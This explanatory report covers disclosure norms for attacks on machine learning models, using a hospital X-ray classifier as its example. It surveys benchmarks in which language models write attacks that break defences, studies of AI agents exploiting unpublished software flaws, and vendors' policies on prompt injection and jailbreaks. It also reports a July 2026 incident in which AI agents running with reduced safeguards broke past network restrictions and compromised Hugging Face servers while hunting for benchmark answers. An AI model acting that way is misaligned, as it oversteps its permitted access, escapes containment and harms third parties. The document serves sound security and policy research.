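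Restricting access protects a model better than hiding its design. The hospital could count queries, and a member of staff who submitted 100,000 nearly identical chest X-rays would stand out. Intrusion detectors are an even clearer case. elShehaby and Matrawy point out that outsiders can neither see nor query these internal systems, so an attacker is very unlikely to get the gradients of one in use. But secrecy does nothing against the attacks they consider most practical, which are blind changes to network traffic that require no knowledge of the model and no queries.

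elShehaby and Matrawy's own recommendation illustrates the danger of preparing for the wrong attacker. They tested about 2,200 configurations and found that a small network with no defence resisted gradient-based attacks better than large networks with adversarial training. Against the largest alterations, the attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time on the small network and more than 50% on the large ones. They attribute part of this to gradient masking, which comes from the type of artificial neuron they used. As with the private digit classifiers, such a model may still be open to other attacks. elShehaby and Matrawy tested only gradient-following ones, so their results say little about the blind changes they consider more realistic.

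### How long a secret lasts

Keeping an attack secret can give defenders time even if it eventually comes out. For an ordinary software flaw, the amount of time depends on how often other people find the same flaw. Suppose, for illustration, that someone else has a 10% chance of finding it each year. The chance that nobody else has found it is then about 95% after six months and about 59% after five years. At that rate, keeping the flaw secret while a patch is written would carry little risk, but keeping it secret for years without fixing it would be too risky.

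That reasoning doesn't carry over easily to models. A software flaw is usually a particular mistake in a particular place, which an attacker has to find, but someone attacking a model doesn't need to rediscover a particular adversarial example. Keeping one example secret protects almost nothing, because an attacker with access to the model or a good substitute can use public tools to make his own, and can make another if the developer blocks one altered image.

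A new method or an unexpected insight is more like a software flaw, because others would have to discover it independently. Cullen and colleagues' use of certificates to guide an attack may be an example. How much time defenders gain from withholding such a method depends on how close other researchers already are to finding it. The idea of tailoring an attack to a defence that masks its gradients has been public since at least 2018, so withholding how to break one more such defence would gain defenders little time.

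### From a published defence to a working attack

A researcher can also publish a description of an attack but withhold the code, so that anyone who wants to use the attack has to write the program themselves. This protects people only if writing the program is difficult, and AI systems may be making it easier.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested a closely related skill: whether language models can write a program that breaks a defence against adversarial examples, given the defence and its code. An attack succeeded if the defended classifier's accuracy fell below half its normal level. The benchmark contains 51 defence implementations that researchers had published and 24 that a teaching course had rewritten to be easy to analyse.

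Some published code is of little use because it is hard to run. To assemble the benchmark, Carlini and colleagues narrowed more than 600,000 papers to 211 that proposed suitably varied defences and had public code. After a few hours of work on each, they got the code from only 46 papers to run. Most failures came from outdated software libraries and missing instructions. These obstacles slow down attackers, but also hospital engineers who want to test a defence before relying on it.

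Using a step-by-step attack procedure, Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 teaching examples (75%) but only 6 of the 51 real implementations. (The paper gives the second figure as 13%, and one of its captions gives the count as 9.) The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke only 13 of the teaching examples but 11 of the real implementations. The gap between the teaching examples and the real implementations suggests that tidying and documenting code can make a large difference to what a model can do with it.

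Most of the difficulty was in the programming. To break a defence, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to run the classifier correctly, then get usable gradients from it, then make a single-step attack work, and finally extend the attack to many steps.

| Stage | Real implementations that got through, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Running the classifier | 31 |
| Getting usable gradients | 22 |
| Attack in one step | 13 |
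| Attack in many steps | 11 |

Half of its 40 failures came at the first stage, before it had tried to attack anything. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, because the models kept calling functions that did not exist in that version. These obstacles should shrink as models get better at programming. Carlini and colleagues noted that scores on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software, had already risen from 4% to 55% in under a year. Their figures date from March 2025, so they are more useful as a baseline than as a measure of what current models can do.

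The attempts were also cheap, at about 51 cents each with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With 6 successes in 51 attempts, each real defence it broke cost a little over four dollars. An attacker looking for any weak product can afford to try many, though the average isn't a reliable guide to the cost of breaking one particular defence.

Giving the models the paper about the defence did not improve their results and sometimes made them worse. Adding a published paper describing a successful attack on the defence did not significantly help either. Carlini and colleagues explain that the models were not yet good enough to use it, and often got stuck before the description of the defence would have been relevant. A better programmer might get past that point and find the same paper very useful. The models also had the defence's code in every case, so the benchmark can't show whether a description would be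 enough without the code.

### Flaws with no public exploit

More recent models have faced a harder test, though in ordinary software rather than classifiers. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) used five software environments for which nobody had published the specific flaw or its fix. Some contained real, still unpatched flaws that the researchers had reported privately. AI agents tried either to write an exploit (a program that takes advantage of the flaw) or to repair the software, and each attempt was scored from 0 to 1. The table shows average scores across seven combinations of a model and its tools.

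| Environment | Attack score | Repair score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| B | 0.324 | 0.379 |
| C | 0.190 | 0.000 |
| D0 | 0.333 | 0.000 |
| D1 | 0.603 | 0.083 |

Repair scored higher in two environments and attack scored higher in three. The two scores use different criteria, so the gap between them doesn't directly measure whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. The attack scores still matter for publication because the agents achieved them without a public exploit to copy. Results varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.600 for attacks and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 0.133, so withholding an exploit might stop someone using GPT-5.6 Sol but barely slow down someone using Claude Opus 5.

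Heldt and colleagues also tested 209 flaws that were already public, and three systems succeeded in 77% to 96% of attacks on them. The comparison doesn't show that publication caused the higher success rates, because the two collections differ in difficulty, scoring and the systems tested. Heldt and colleagues say that they cannot isolate the effect of disclosure.

A smaller experiment tests more directly what a description adds. An agent running GPT-6 Sol worked on the five nonpublic environments with or without a hint about where in the code the flaw was. In seven matched pairs of attacks, the hint improved one score, lowered two and left four unchanged. In nine pairs of repairs, it improved one and left eight unchanged. These results give no sign that the hint helped attackers, but an experiment with so few pairs could easily miss a substantial effect.

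The study also suggests that a published fix may prevent fewer attacks than it seems to. Of 524 test intervals in which a defending agent had stopped the original exploit, another exploit still worked in 92 (about 18%), though some of these were tests of unfinished repairs. In a separate series of contests, the attacking agent could read the defender's patch before responding. It won 115 of 117 rounds, but a patch that broke the software also counted as a win for the attacker. In one round that the researchers reviewed in detail, the patch stopped the original exploit, but the attacker read the patch and found a way around it. Attackers can therefore use a published fix to work out where to look next.

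AI agents have also broken into real systems without a published attack to follow. Heldt and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents, running with reduced safeguards, exploited previously unknown flaws to get past network restrictions. The agents then compromised servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while looking for the solutions to a benchmark.

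An AI system could supply much of the programming skill that someone attacking the hospital's classifier once needed to turn a published method into a working program. Withholding only the code while publishing a full description is therefore likely to protect patients less than it once did. The attacker would still need access to the classifier or a good substitute and, for membership inference, the patient's scan. A coding agent might help him steal these, but it can't work them out from a paper.

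## What do security research norms ask of authors?

Security researchers debated when to publish attacks long before the first attacks on X-ray classifiers. For ordinary software, most now accept coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher first reports a flaw to those who can fix it, then tells the public after an agreed delay. Conferences have also added rules about how papers should address their own risks. Published papers suggest that security authors report disclosure more often than they weigh harms against benefits, and that researchers who attack language models often do neither.

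### From secrecy to coordinated disclosure

Software makers used to prefer that flaws stay secret, and a researcher who reported one privately had no way to make them fix it. In the 1990s, frustrated researchers began posting full details of flaws on public mailing lists such as Bugtraq. This practice, known as full disclosure, let users protect themselves and it embarrassed software makers into fixing the flaws, but attackers could read the lists too.

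*NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) explains why attackers often exploit a disclosed flaw before defenders can fix it. A criminal can set other work aside to exploit a promising flaw, while a hospital's security staff already have alerts to sort through and systems to maintain. The paper cites a 2022 report by the security company Rapid7 as finding that attackers used more than half of widely exploited flaws within a day of disclosure. That figure covers only widely exploited flaws, so the average flaw may be much less urgent.

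Coordinated disclosure gives the vendor time to act on a flaw before researchers publish it, but does not let the vendor keep it secret indefinitely. The practice is now common enough to have an international standard, ISO/IEC 29147.

### The procedure, step by step

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in the program that carries X-rays from the scanner to the hospital's classifier. The flaw lets an outsider replace one patient's scan with another's. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) covers the vendor's duties in such a case. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issued this guidance in July 2026 with the US National Security Agency and the Japanese, Dutch and British cybersecurity agencies.

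The vendor should start before anyone has reported anything, by publishing a policy that tells researchers what they may test and how to report what they find. The policy should promise not to sue those who follow it in good faith. It can forbid them to copy patients' data or install malware, and should let them exploit a flaw only as far as they need to confirm it. After that, the procedure runs as follows:

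1. The researcher reports the flaw through the vendor's chosen channel, with a summary or a proof of concept, which is a small demonstration that the flaw is real.
2. The vendor replies promptly, for example within two to three business days. Its staff confirm the flaw and judge how serious it is, without assuming that customers have followed earlier security advice.
3. The vendor develops a fix or a workaround and lets the researcher check that it works. Its developers also look for the same kind of mistake elsewhere in the product.
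4. Both sides keep the flaw confidential for a period that they have agreed, and adjust the period if the fix needs more time.
5. The vendor publishes an advisory that gives the affected versions, the cause and the remedy, and credits the researcher if she wishes. The flaw also gets an entry in CVE, a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

CISA and its partners do not say how long the delay in the fourth step should be. A policy can set a fixed period, a minimum or maximum, or a starting point for negotiation. Lent and colleagues suggest contacting the vendor 60 to 90 days before publication. A longer delay isn't necessarily safer, because an attacker may find the flaw independently, and every additional party who knows about it could leak it.

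The fifth step still matters after the vendor has a fix. Some vendors fix a flaw without mentioning it in the release notes, which is called a silent fix. Customers are then much less likely to install the update. CISA and its partners advise vendors against silent fixes and against blanket non-disclosure agreements, which would stop the researcher from warning anyone.

The guidance is for vendors, so it doesn't say how long a researcher should wait for a vendor to reply. It does recommend intermediaries such as national response teams, and CISA itself coordinates disclosure for medical devices. Even finding someone to contact can be difficult. One of the 24 security researchers interviewed for *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research* (Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) said it was sometimes unclear which software library contained the flaw, let alone who maintained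 it.

Disclosure is hardest to decide when the vendor no longer exists. Lent and colleagues retell a dilemma by Tadayoshi Kohno and others about a flaw in an implanted medical device whose manufacturer has closed. Publishing the flaw would respect patients' right to decide about their own bodies, but it would frighten people whose implants nobody can repair. Kohno's team showed that different moral theories support different answers. A researcher can also tell only a national response team or a trusted group of specialists, which makes sense if they can help the patients. If they can't, secrecy does not protect the patients from an attacker who finds the flaw independently.

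### Rules for papers

Coordinated disclosure tells a researcher whom to warn and in what order. It doesn't tell her whether to do the research at all, or how to treat people whom no vendor represents. For those questions, security researchers usually turn to the Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012. It adapted an earlier set of principles for biomedical research to computing, and has four of its own:

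- Respect for persons covers informed consent and the protection of vulnerable people.
- Beneficence means keeping data confidential and weighing the harms of the research against its benefits.
- Justice means sharing burdens and benefits fairly.
- Respect for law and public interest includes complying with data protection law.

Beneficence is the principle most relevant to publishing attacks, but it gives an author no method for weighing the harm of a possible misdiagnosis against the benefit of a better-tested classifier. Senior researchers have called the report hard to act on, and the department has since archived it without replacing it.

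Security conferences were slow to adopt rules on research ethics. *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, by Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, traced these rules through 99 calls for papers at the four leading conferences (USENIX Security, IEEE S&P, ACM CCS and NDSS). USENIX Security was the first to mention research ethics, in a single sentence in 2013, and all four mentioned it by 2017. None referred to the Menlo Report until 2022.

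A scandal sped up the adoption of ethics review at security conferences. In 2021 IEEE S&P accepted a paper by researchers who had submitted deliberately flawed code to the Linux operating system without the consent of the developers who had to review it. The researchers' university ethics board had decided that the study did not involve human subjects, so its approval did not protect the developers. The researchers withdrew the paper after an outcry, and IEEE S&P and USENIX Security set up research ethics committees in 2022.

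USENIX Security now has the most detailed rules of the four. Its 2026 *Announcement and Call for Papers* requires every paper to have an ethics appendix of up to one page. By default, the appendix contains a stakeholder analysis, in which the authors list everyone their work could affect and describe the possible effects. Authors can use another approach if they justify it. They must consider the effects of the research and, separately, the effects of publishing it, both now and in the future. They must also describe the harms they could not prevent and explain why they decided to do the research and why they decided to publish it.

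Authors need to decide separately whether to do the research and whether to publish it. If they develop an attack on a hospital's classifier using their own copy of the model and public images, the research may harm nobody, but publishing it could still help someone attack the hospital. An ethics review that covered only the experiments would miss that risk.

USENIX tells authors not to decide first and then look for an ethical argument to support the decision. They also cannot rely on the fact that an earlier paper did the same thing, because circumstances and knowledge change. Approval from an institution's ethics board is not enough, since such boards rarely know much about security. Authors and reviewers must also accept that the right decision is sometimes not to publish finished work.

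### When authors must tell the vendor

USENIX expects authors to report a vulnerability to those responsible for the product as soon as they discover it. Authors who want to wait must show that waiting is better for users or for people in general. If they have told nobody by the time they submit and have no convincing reason, reviewers may reject the paper.

USENIX gives two reasons for reporting early: attackers may find the same flaw independently, and the vendor may need time to fix it. Telling the vendor before peer review can also spare reviewers a difficult choice. In another of Kohno's imagined dilemmas, which Lent and colleagues also retell, a company researcher reviews an anonymous paper that reveals a severe flaw in his employer's software. Warning his employer would break the confidentiality of peer review, but keeping quiet would leave the software's users exposed.

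The conference calendar also delays publication. The conference scheduled papers from its second 2026 deadline, 5 February, for release on 12 August. A vendor told of a flaw on the day of that deadline would have had 188 days before release, at least twice what Lent and colleagues recommend. Authors who submitted in the first round could ask for an embargo until the same August date, which would have given a vendor almost a year. But authors are free to post a preprint during review, which would end the vendor's head start.

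### The duty to share code

USENIX also requires authors to share their artifacts, meaning the code, data and other materials behind a paper. In 2026 it made the deadline earlier, so artifacts have to be available when authors submit. A second appendix, on open science, must list every artifact that reviewers need to evaluate the paper.

The most useful artifact from a paper about an attack may be the attack itself. USENIX allows authors to withhold artifacts if they explain why, and gives three examples of acceptable reasons. Two are a licence that forbids sharing and preventing harm connected with the people studied. The third, written for attack research, is "to prevent adversarial methods from being used adversarially before defenses are deployed".

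These are examples, so authors can argue for other reasons. The third describes a temporary problem, in which authors withhold their code until hospitals have installed a defence. That works for the scan-swapping flaw, because the vendor can send out an update. But no current defence against altered images is fully satisfactory, so authors who relied on this reason might have to withhold their code indefinitely.

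The rules are also unclear about code that reviewers may see but the public should not. USENIX lets authors explain why an artifact can't be available during review or after publication, but it also accepts papers only on the condition that any artifact supplied at submission stays publicly available. An author who shows reviewers dangerous code so that they can check her results may therefore have to release it. If she withholds it, the reviewers have to judge the attack without running it.

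The ethics appendix requires the author to justify publishing her findings, while the open-science appendix requires her to justify *not* publishing her code. If releasing the code would let many more people carry out the attack, the presumption in favour of release applies to the riskier part of the paper. There is still a good reason for that presumption, because the hospital can't use an attack to test its systems if nobody can reproduce it.

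### What reviewers can do

At USENIX Security, the chairs can reject a paper without review if its ethics appendix is missing or inadequate. Hantke and colleagues describe how conferences with an ethics committee usually handle less obvious problems. A reviewer flags the paper, and one or two committee members read it and question the authors anonymously through the submission system. The committee then makes a recommendation, but the programme chairs decide whether to reject the paper.

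Most of the 20 researchers whom Hantke's team interviewed saw rejection as essential, but as a last resort. Authors can fix some problems during review, such as forgetting to inform a vendor, but they can't undo mistreating participants. Conferences have sometimes published a controversial paper with a statement about its ethics on the first page. One former chair valued this as a warning to others, but another interviewee pointed out that people often read the preprint, which doesn't include the statement.

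In using these powers, reviewers depend on what authors choose to tell them. As one researcher told Sri Ramulu and colleagues: "You can determine if they address the ethics issues in their write-up." Reviewers also disagree about ethics. One interviewee complained of colleagues who thought it unethical to attack an American company's firewall but acceptable to breach China's national one, and who still insisted that ethics was clear-cut. Another, who spoke to Hantke's team, had seen one of the four conferences reject a paper on ethical grounds and another accept it.

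A common complaint is that the committees act too late, after the research is finished. By then they can't prevent harm to participants or live systems, but they can still keep an unpublished attack out of the proceedings. This protects patients only if the authors haven't already posted the attack and don't publish it elsewhere. Two interviewees dismissed concerns about publication elsewhere because papers in lesser venues have little academic impact, but an attacker has no reason to care about a conference's prestige.

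### What authors write

Sri Ramulu and colleagues reviewed all 1,154 papers that the four conferences published in 2024 to find out what authors do in practice. None of the conferences required a discussion of ethics that year. The percentages here are calculated from their counts.

| Conference | Papers | Discuss ethics at all | Balance harms and benefits | Mention disclosing a vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
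| USENIX Security | 416 | 34% | 19% | 28% |
| IEEE S&P | 269 | 28% | 12% | 20% |
| NDSS | 140 | 21% | 11% | 24% |
| ACM CCS | 329 | 21% | 10% | 16% |
| All four | 1,154 | 27% | 14% | 22% |

In all, 839 papers did not discuss ethics, and only 159 weighed harms against benefits. Hantke's team searched for keywords and found ethics-related terms in 22% of papers from the same year. The two results are close enough to suggest that the low overall figure is not due to how one team read the papers.

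The 14% does not measure how many authors met their obligations. Many of the 839 papers were theoretical or proposed better system designs, and some of those may have had few harms to weigh. But the 159 include papers that merely asserted that the benefits of disclosing a flaw outweighed the harms. The count also combines harm from doing research with harm from publishing it, so the share of authors who considered what an attacker might do with their paper was probably lower than 14%.

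Of the 116 papers that involved human subjects, 102 (88%) discussed ethics, compared with 213 of the other 1,038 (about 21%). Researchers who study people have ethics boards, consent forms and decades of examples to follow. An author who attacks a model on her own computer has no participants and may conclude that ethics doesn't apply to her.

The interviews suggest that authors think about these questions more than they write about them. Several had dropped ideas because they could find no ethical way to carry them out, and published papers don't mention such decisions. Most said they weighed harm against benefit, though many relied on instinct and experience rather than a set method. "There can be harm in what we release," one said, before turning to the good that the research might do. However, the interviewees had agreed to discuss ethics, and Sri Ramulu's team had recruited them through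 professional contacts, so they probably care about the subject more than most authors do.

### What compulsory sections changed

USENIX Security made ethics sections compulsory in 2025. According to Hantke and colleagues, the change surprised many authors, and the conference rejected over 20% of submissions in the first round, mainly because they lacked the section. A programme chair said that "almost anyone I've talked to hates" the requirement.

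More than half of Hantke's interviewees nevertheless said that writing such sections helped them reflect on their work. One had thought harder about ethics for that conference than for any other. But two junior researchers admitted to copying phrases from other papers or having a language model write the section. Several interviewees suggested a checklist like the one at NeurIPS, which would make it harder to omit something by accident but wouldn't necessarily make anyone think harder. Michel and colleagues, for example, candidly named a risk in their answer to the NeurIPS question on broader impacts but dismissed it too easily.

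Nobody has yet shown that compulsory sections lead authors to publish fewer dangerous details. Comparing what authors withheld, or whom they warned, before and after the rule would be a better test than counting sections, because the rule will raise that count to nearly 100% whatever authors think. Some of the people evaluating the system also help run it. Ben Stock, who worked on Hantke's study, co-chairs USENIX Security 2026, and Kohno, who worked on Sri Ramulu's, has helped chair its ethics committee. Both studies openly report criticism of the rules but recommend building on them.

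### Attacks on language models

Many researchers who attack AI models publish outside the four security conferences and may never have learned these norms. Lent and colleagues examined 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language technology, published between 2019 and 2024 at language processing conferences and workshops. The papers covered adversarial examples, hidden triggers planted in models, and attacks that reconstruct private data.

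Lent and colleagues report that 41 of the 80 papers did not discuss ethics. None said that its authors had told a vendor about a weakness before publishing. About 37% mentioned possible misuse of the work, but none discussed dual use, which Lent and colleagues count separately. This report uses "dual use" more broadly to include misuse, so the papers that warned of misuse had at least recognised the problem.

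Authors disagreed about whether their work carried any risk. Some who proposed defences called them unlikely or even impossible to misuse, while others warned that attackers could study a defence to get around it. The certificate-guided attack by Cullen and colleagues supports that warning.

The survey also shows how hard it is to satisfy both norms at once. Readers could not get working code for 36% of the papers, because the authors had released none or because the link was broken or led to an empty folder. Lent and colleagues count this as a failure of public disclosure, since defenders must then rebuild the attack themselves. But withholding code to protect people could count as minimising harm. The percentage doesn't distinguish caution from neglect, although a broken link looks more like neglect. Lent and colleagues recommend that authors release code where appropriate and otherwise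 explain why not. They add that authors who think their code is too dangerous to release should ask whether they ought to publish the paper at all.

None of the 80 papers reported disclosing its attack to a vendor, though some authors may have done so without mentioning it. Lent and colleagues found a good example of disclosure outside their sample, in a 2024 paper by Carlini and others on stealing part of a commercial language model. Carlini's team told OpenAI about the attack and published only after the company had reduced the risk. For most of the 80 papers, there was no obvious vendor to contact, because the researchers had often attacked small models they had trained themselves or older public models such as BERT, which Google released but many people still use in their own copies.

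## Why do weaknesses in AI models fit vulnerability disclosure badly?

Coordinated disclosure works when a researcher can point to a product, show that it is broken and tell someone who can repair it. The flaw that lets an outsider swap patients' scans meets all three conditions, but a weakness in the classifier itself may meet none. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023) sets out the conclusions of a July 2022 meeting where security specialists, machine learning researchers, lawyers and US officials discussed how the two kinds of problem differ.

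### Software bugs and model weaknesses

| | Flaw in the program that carries the scans | Classifier that altered scans can fool |
|---|---|---|
| Can others reproduce it? | Yes, on any copy of the same version | Yes on a saved copy, perhaps not after retraining |
| Is it clearly broken? | An outsider can swap scans or can't | The model makes some mistakes anyway |
| Is there a patch? | Usually | Retraining may help, often at a cost |
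| Who owns it? | The program's vendor | Perhaps the vendor, the supplier of an underlying model, or nobody |
| Who else has it? | Users of the affected versions | Probably users of most similar models |

People sometimes exaggerate how much harder weaknesses in AI models are to reproduce than software flaws. If an X-ray classifier is a saved file, the same altered image will normally get the same wrong answer every time. Reproduction is harder when the vendor runs the model on its own servers. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *FLARE-AI* that users of such a service often can't see which version they are using, and that outsiders may be unable to repeat a test once the vendor has changed the model. Musser and colleagues add that some developers retrain continuously or adjust a central model for each site, so an attack on one copy may fail on another.

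It is harder to say what counts as a vulnerability in an AI model than in conventional software. Musser and colleagues give the example of someone whose sunglasses confuse a face recogniser, who may be attacking the system or just shading their eyes from the sun. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell and Ghosh, 2024) observes that everyone expects a spam filter to miss some spam, so a vendor learns very little from a report of one missed email.

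A larger sample helps only if the researcher chose it fairly. Suppose a vendor advertises an error rate of 5%, and a researcher finds 10 errors in 100 randomly chosen scans. If the advertised rate were correct, she would see that many errors or more only about 3% of the time, so she has a reasonable case that the rate is wrong. If she had altered the 100 scans to make the model fail, even 100 errors would not contradict the advertised rate, which describes ordinary scans. With altered scans, she has to report a procedure that reliably causes errors. Cattell and Ghosh make the same point about spam filters, where a report becomes valuable once it describes an easy way past the filter. That kind of report is also the most useful to an attacker.

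A software patch eventually makes a vulnerability report harmless, at least for customers who install it. Repairing an AI model may require expensive retraining, which can also make the model less accurate on ordinary inputs, and sometimes no repair is feasible. Musser and colleagues therefore expect developers to keep models with known weaknesses in use and limit the damage in other ways.

A software flaw can also affect many products, for instance through a shared library, but a hospital can check the library's version number to see whether it has the flawed one. Cattell and Ghosh class adversarial examples as a design failure common to all models of a similar type, which better training data won't fix. They also consider most such attacks a low priority because simpler ones exist. For example, marines once hid in a large box to get past a model that monitored camera footage.

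The workshop's participants did not think these differences justified a separate disclosure process for AI, but Cattell and Ghosh do. Some weaknesses in models clearly fit the existing process. The email security company Proofpoint, for example, ran a filter that returned its exact scores, which made the model easier for attackers to copy. The filter had an identifiable owner that could respond by returning less information.

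### A weakness in a privacy defence

Coordinated disclosure is harder to apply when a researcher finds that training with differential privacy makes image classifiers easier to fool. Tursynbek and colleagues published such a result in 2020, but we can still ask what coordinated disclosure would have required of someone who had just discovered it.

A researcher who finds an attack on models trained with differential privacy would struggle to find the right people to notify, because nobody owns the method. The maintainers of software libraries for private training are easy to find, but their code works as documented. The affected products belong to vendors who used the method, and many of them won't have advertised it. She could also tell a national response team, but it would struggle to find those vendors too.

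A 90-day delay would therefore help only some of the affected vendors. If 40 vendors use private training and she can identify five, those five could use the 90 days to retest their models and perhaps retrain them with a smaller clipping limit, though getting a new model into hospitals could take much longer. The other 35 would learn of the problem 90 days later than they could have. The delay would be most useful to the library maintainers, who might need only a few weeks to change a risky default setting or add a warning before the paper appeared.

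It would also be hard to agree on when the problem was fixed. The researcher could ask vendors to make private models as robust as ordinary ones, but in experiments by Tursynbek and colleagues even the ordinary model misread about a fifth of moderately altered digits. The gap in robustness also depends on the size of the alteration, and Boenisch and colleagues found that it can reverse when alterations are larger.

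A vendor could also close the gap by abandoning differential privacy, which would expose the patients it protects. A usable definition of "fixed" would have to specify which attacks the model must withstand, the largest alteration to an input, the minimum accuracy and the privacy guarantee that the vendor must keep. Even then, someone might invent a stronger attack the following year and reopen the case.

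Coordinated disclosure would achieve fairly little here. The researcher would do better to give the library maintainers a brief warning and then publish, because only publication would reach the vendors she can't identify. Coordinated disclosure would suit her much better if she had found that one company's classifier was unusually fragile.

### What AI vendors accept

A vendor may not want a researcher's report, even if she knows whom to contact. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors selected from the product lists of the market research company Gartner. They found no reporting channel at 96 of them (36%), and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI weaknesses in their policies.

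Piao and colleagues also sorted the vendors by how they treat reports about AI:

- 46 offer some way to report AI problems. Nine of these actively encourage reports, 29 fold them into their ordinary rules, and eight direct them to a separate channel that pays no reward.
- 115 accept security reports but have no policy on AI.
- 103 either have no channel at all (96) or explicitly refuse reports about AI (seven).

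(The 46 and the seven total more than the 48 vendors said to mention AI, so the categories don't match exactly.) A vendor whose policy doesn't mention AI may still act on a report. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had such a policy but fixed a flaw that let attackers run code through prompt injection.

The next table shows how often vendors' policies explicitly accept or exclude some types of problem.

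| Type of problem | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model or its parameters) | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning (corrupting the training data) | 6 | 1 |
| Inference attacks | 4 | 1 |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements by the model) | 1 | 6 |

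Piao and colleagues correctly report that adversarial examples are in scope 80% of the time, but that figure rests on five mentions among 264 vendors. Most researchers with an adversarial example to report would find nothing about it in the vendor's policy. The same is true of inference attacks, which presumably include membership inference.

Vendors most readily accept problems they can describe as ordinary security breaches, such as one customer reading another's data. Eight vendors excluded some AI problems because the reporter could show too little impact on security, and seven because the model was behaving as expected. Five objected that nobody could reproduce the problem consistently. Google said it rejected jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and may be infeasible to prevent fully. OpenAI wrote that model safety problems are not flaws that "can be fixed directly".

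It makes sense not to pay a bounty for the hundredth report of a problem that nobody can repair, but there should still be somewhere to send the report, since customers may need a warning most when there is no patch. Some vendors also act slowly on the reports they receive. Piao and colleagues recount that Boucher and others told companies that an invisible change to text could mislead their commercial language systems, but got little response, and most of the companies did not fix the problem at the time.

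Vendors' disclosure policies match academic research more closely than they match reported incidents. Over half of the AI security papers that Piao and colleagues examined study adversarial examples, data poisoning or model extraction. Among about 320 public incidents linked to the vendors in their sample, adversarial examples and model theft together made up less than 10%. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41%, but only 5% of vendors accept reports about these problems.

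This doesn't show that vendors have their priorities wrong. Piao and colleagues acknowledge that the incident database depends on news coverage and public submissions, so it probably misses attacks that nobody noticed. But the policies did lag behind the research. Academics published the first model extraction attack in 2016, and Google and Microsoft became the first vendors to list such attacks as in scope only in 2023, though some vendors may have accepted them earlier under general rules.

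Piao and colleagues also warn that their findings may not apply to smaller vendors with niche products. The company behind the hospital's classifier could well be such a vendor.

### Coordinated flaw disclosure

Cattell and Ghosh want to ask whether a system breaks its developer's own promises, instead of the general question of whether something is a vulnerability. Under their proposal, coordinated flaw disclosure, the vendor publishes a card describing the whole system. The card gives the system's intent, meaning what it should do and how well, and its scope, which lists known problems that the vendor can't or won't fix within about a year.

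A researcher who finds a violation submits the inputs and the outputs the system should not have produced. The vendor checks whether these examples support the claim, then whether the reported behavior is in scope and contradicts the system's stated intent. If the vendor rejects the report, the researcher can appeal to an independent panel, which may examine confidential data that the vendor wouldn't show her. Software would verify accepted flaws automatically and retest for them later, because a problem that retraining removes can return in the next version.

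The panel is the most useful part of the proposal because the vendor of a closed model may be the only one who can check a claim, and has an interest in rejecting it. Longpre and colleagues describe a trial at the 2024 DEF CON hacking conference in which participants received model cards, submitted statistical evidence and took disputes to an independent panel. They consider the trial proof that the process is feasible, though a dispute with an unwilling company is harder to run than an event that everyone has agreed to join.

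The weakness of relying on model cards is that vendors write them. In one of their sample scope statements, Cattell and Ghosh warn that an image model is vulnerable to a common type of adversarial example and that people should not use it for sensitive applications. The hospital's vendor could use such a statement to reject every report about altered X-rays, though a hospital that read it would have known not to buy the product. A vendor might also avoid making any promise about altered images. Cattell and Ghosh concede that cards have no standard format and that many models have no public card.

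Their process also doesn't work for private training, because a training method has no card. The researcher could only report individual products whose vendors had promised a certain level of robustness.

### One report for many recipients

Researchers also often don't know where to send a report, and a flaw shared by several models may require several reports. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security agencies and incident databases. One form had 7 fields and another had 53. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models might have the same flaw.

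Their own system, FLARE-AI, accepts reports of every kind of flaw. It starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. In the last case, the system directs people to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence can be a crime. Only six fields are compulsory. The reporter can download the report or have the system send it to any of several dozen developers, agencies and databases. FLARE-AI does not store reports by default.

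Recipients can still decide that a report is outside their rules. A report must also name an affected model to be routed automatically, so the researcher with the finding about private training would still have to work out which products used it. Longpre and colleagues refined the form with 49 experts, including researchers who used prototypes to report real flaws, but they have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

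Sending a report to more people also increases the risk of a leak. If each recipient independently had a 2% chance of leaking an unrepaired flaw, the chance of at least one leak would be about 33% with 20 recipients. The reporter should therefore send the report only to people who can do something about the flaw, at least until the flaw is public.

### Do models get CVE identifiers?

A CVE identifier gives a flaw one shared name, so a hospital can find out whether it uses an affected product. This can work for AI. For example, a record in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists the versions of GitLab, a software development platform, in which an attacker could use prompt injection to read private content. The identifier is for the application around the model.

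NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* defends that division by comparing a model to a database, which works as designed when it answers a harmful query that an application failed to filter. Membership inference and adversarial examples affect models in general, so an identifier for one model would give that model's users nothing to act on. NVIDIA allows one possible exception, for models deliberately sabotaged through poisoned training data, because that sabotage is specific to one file.

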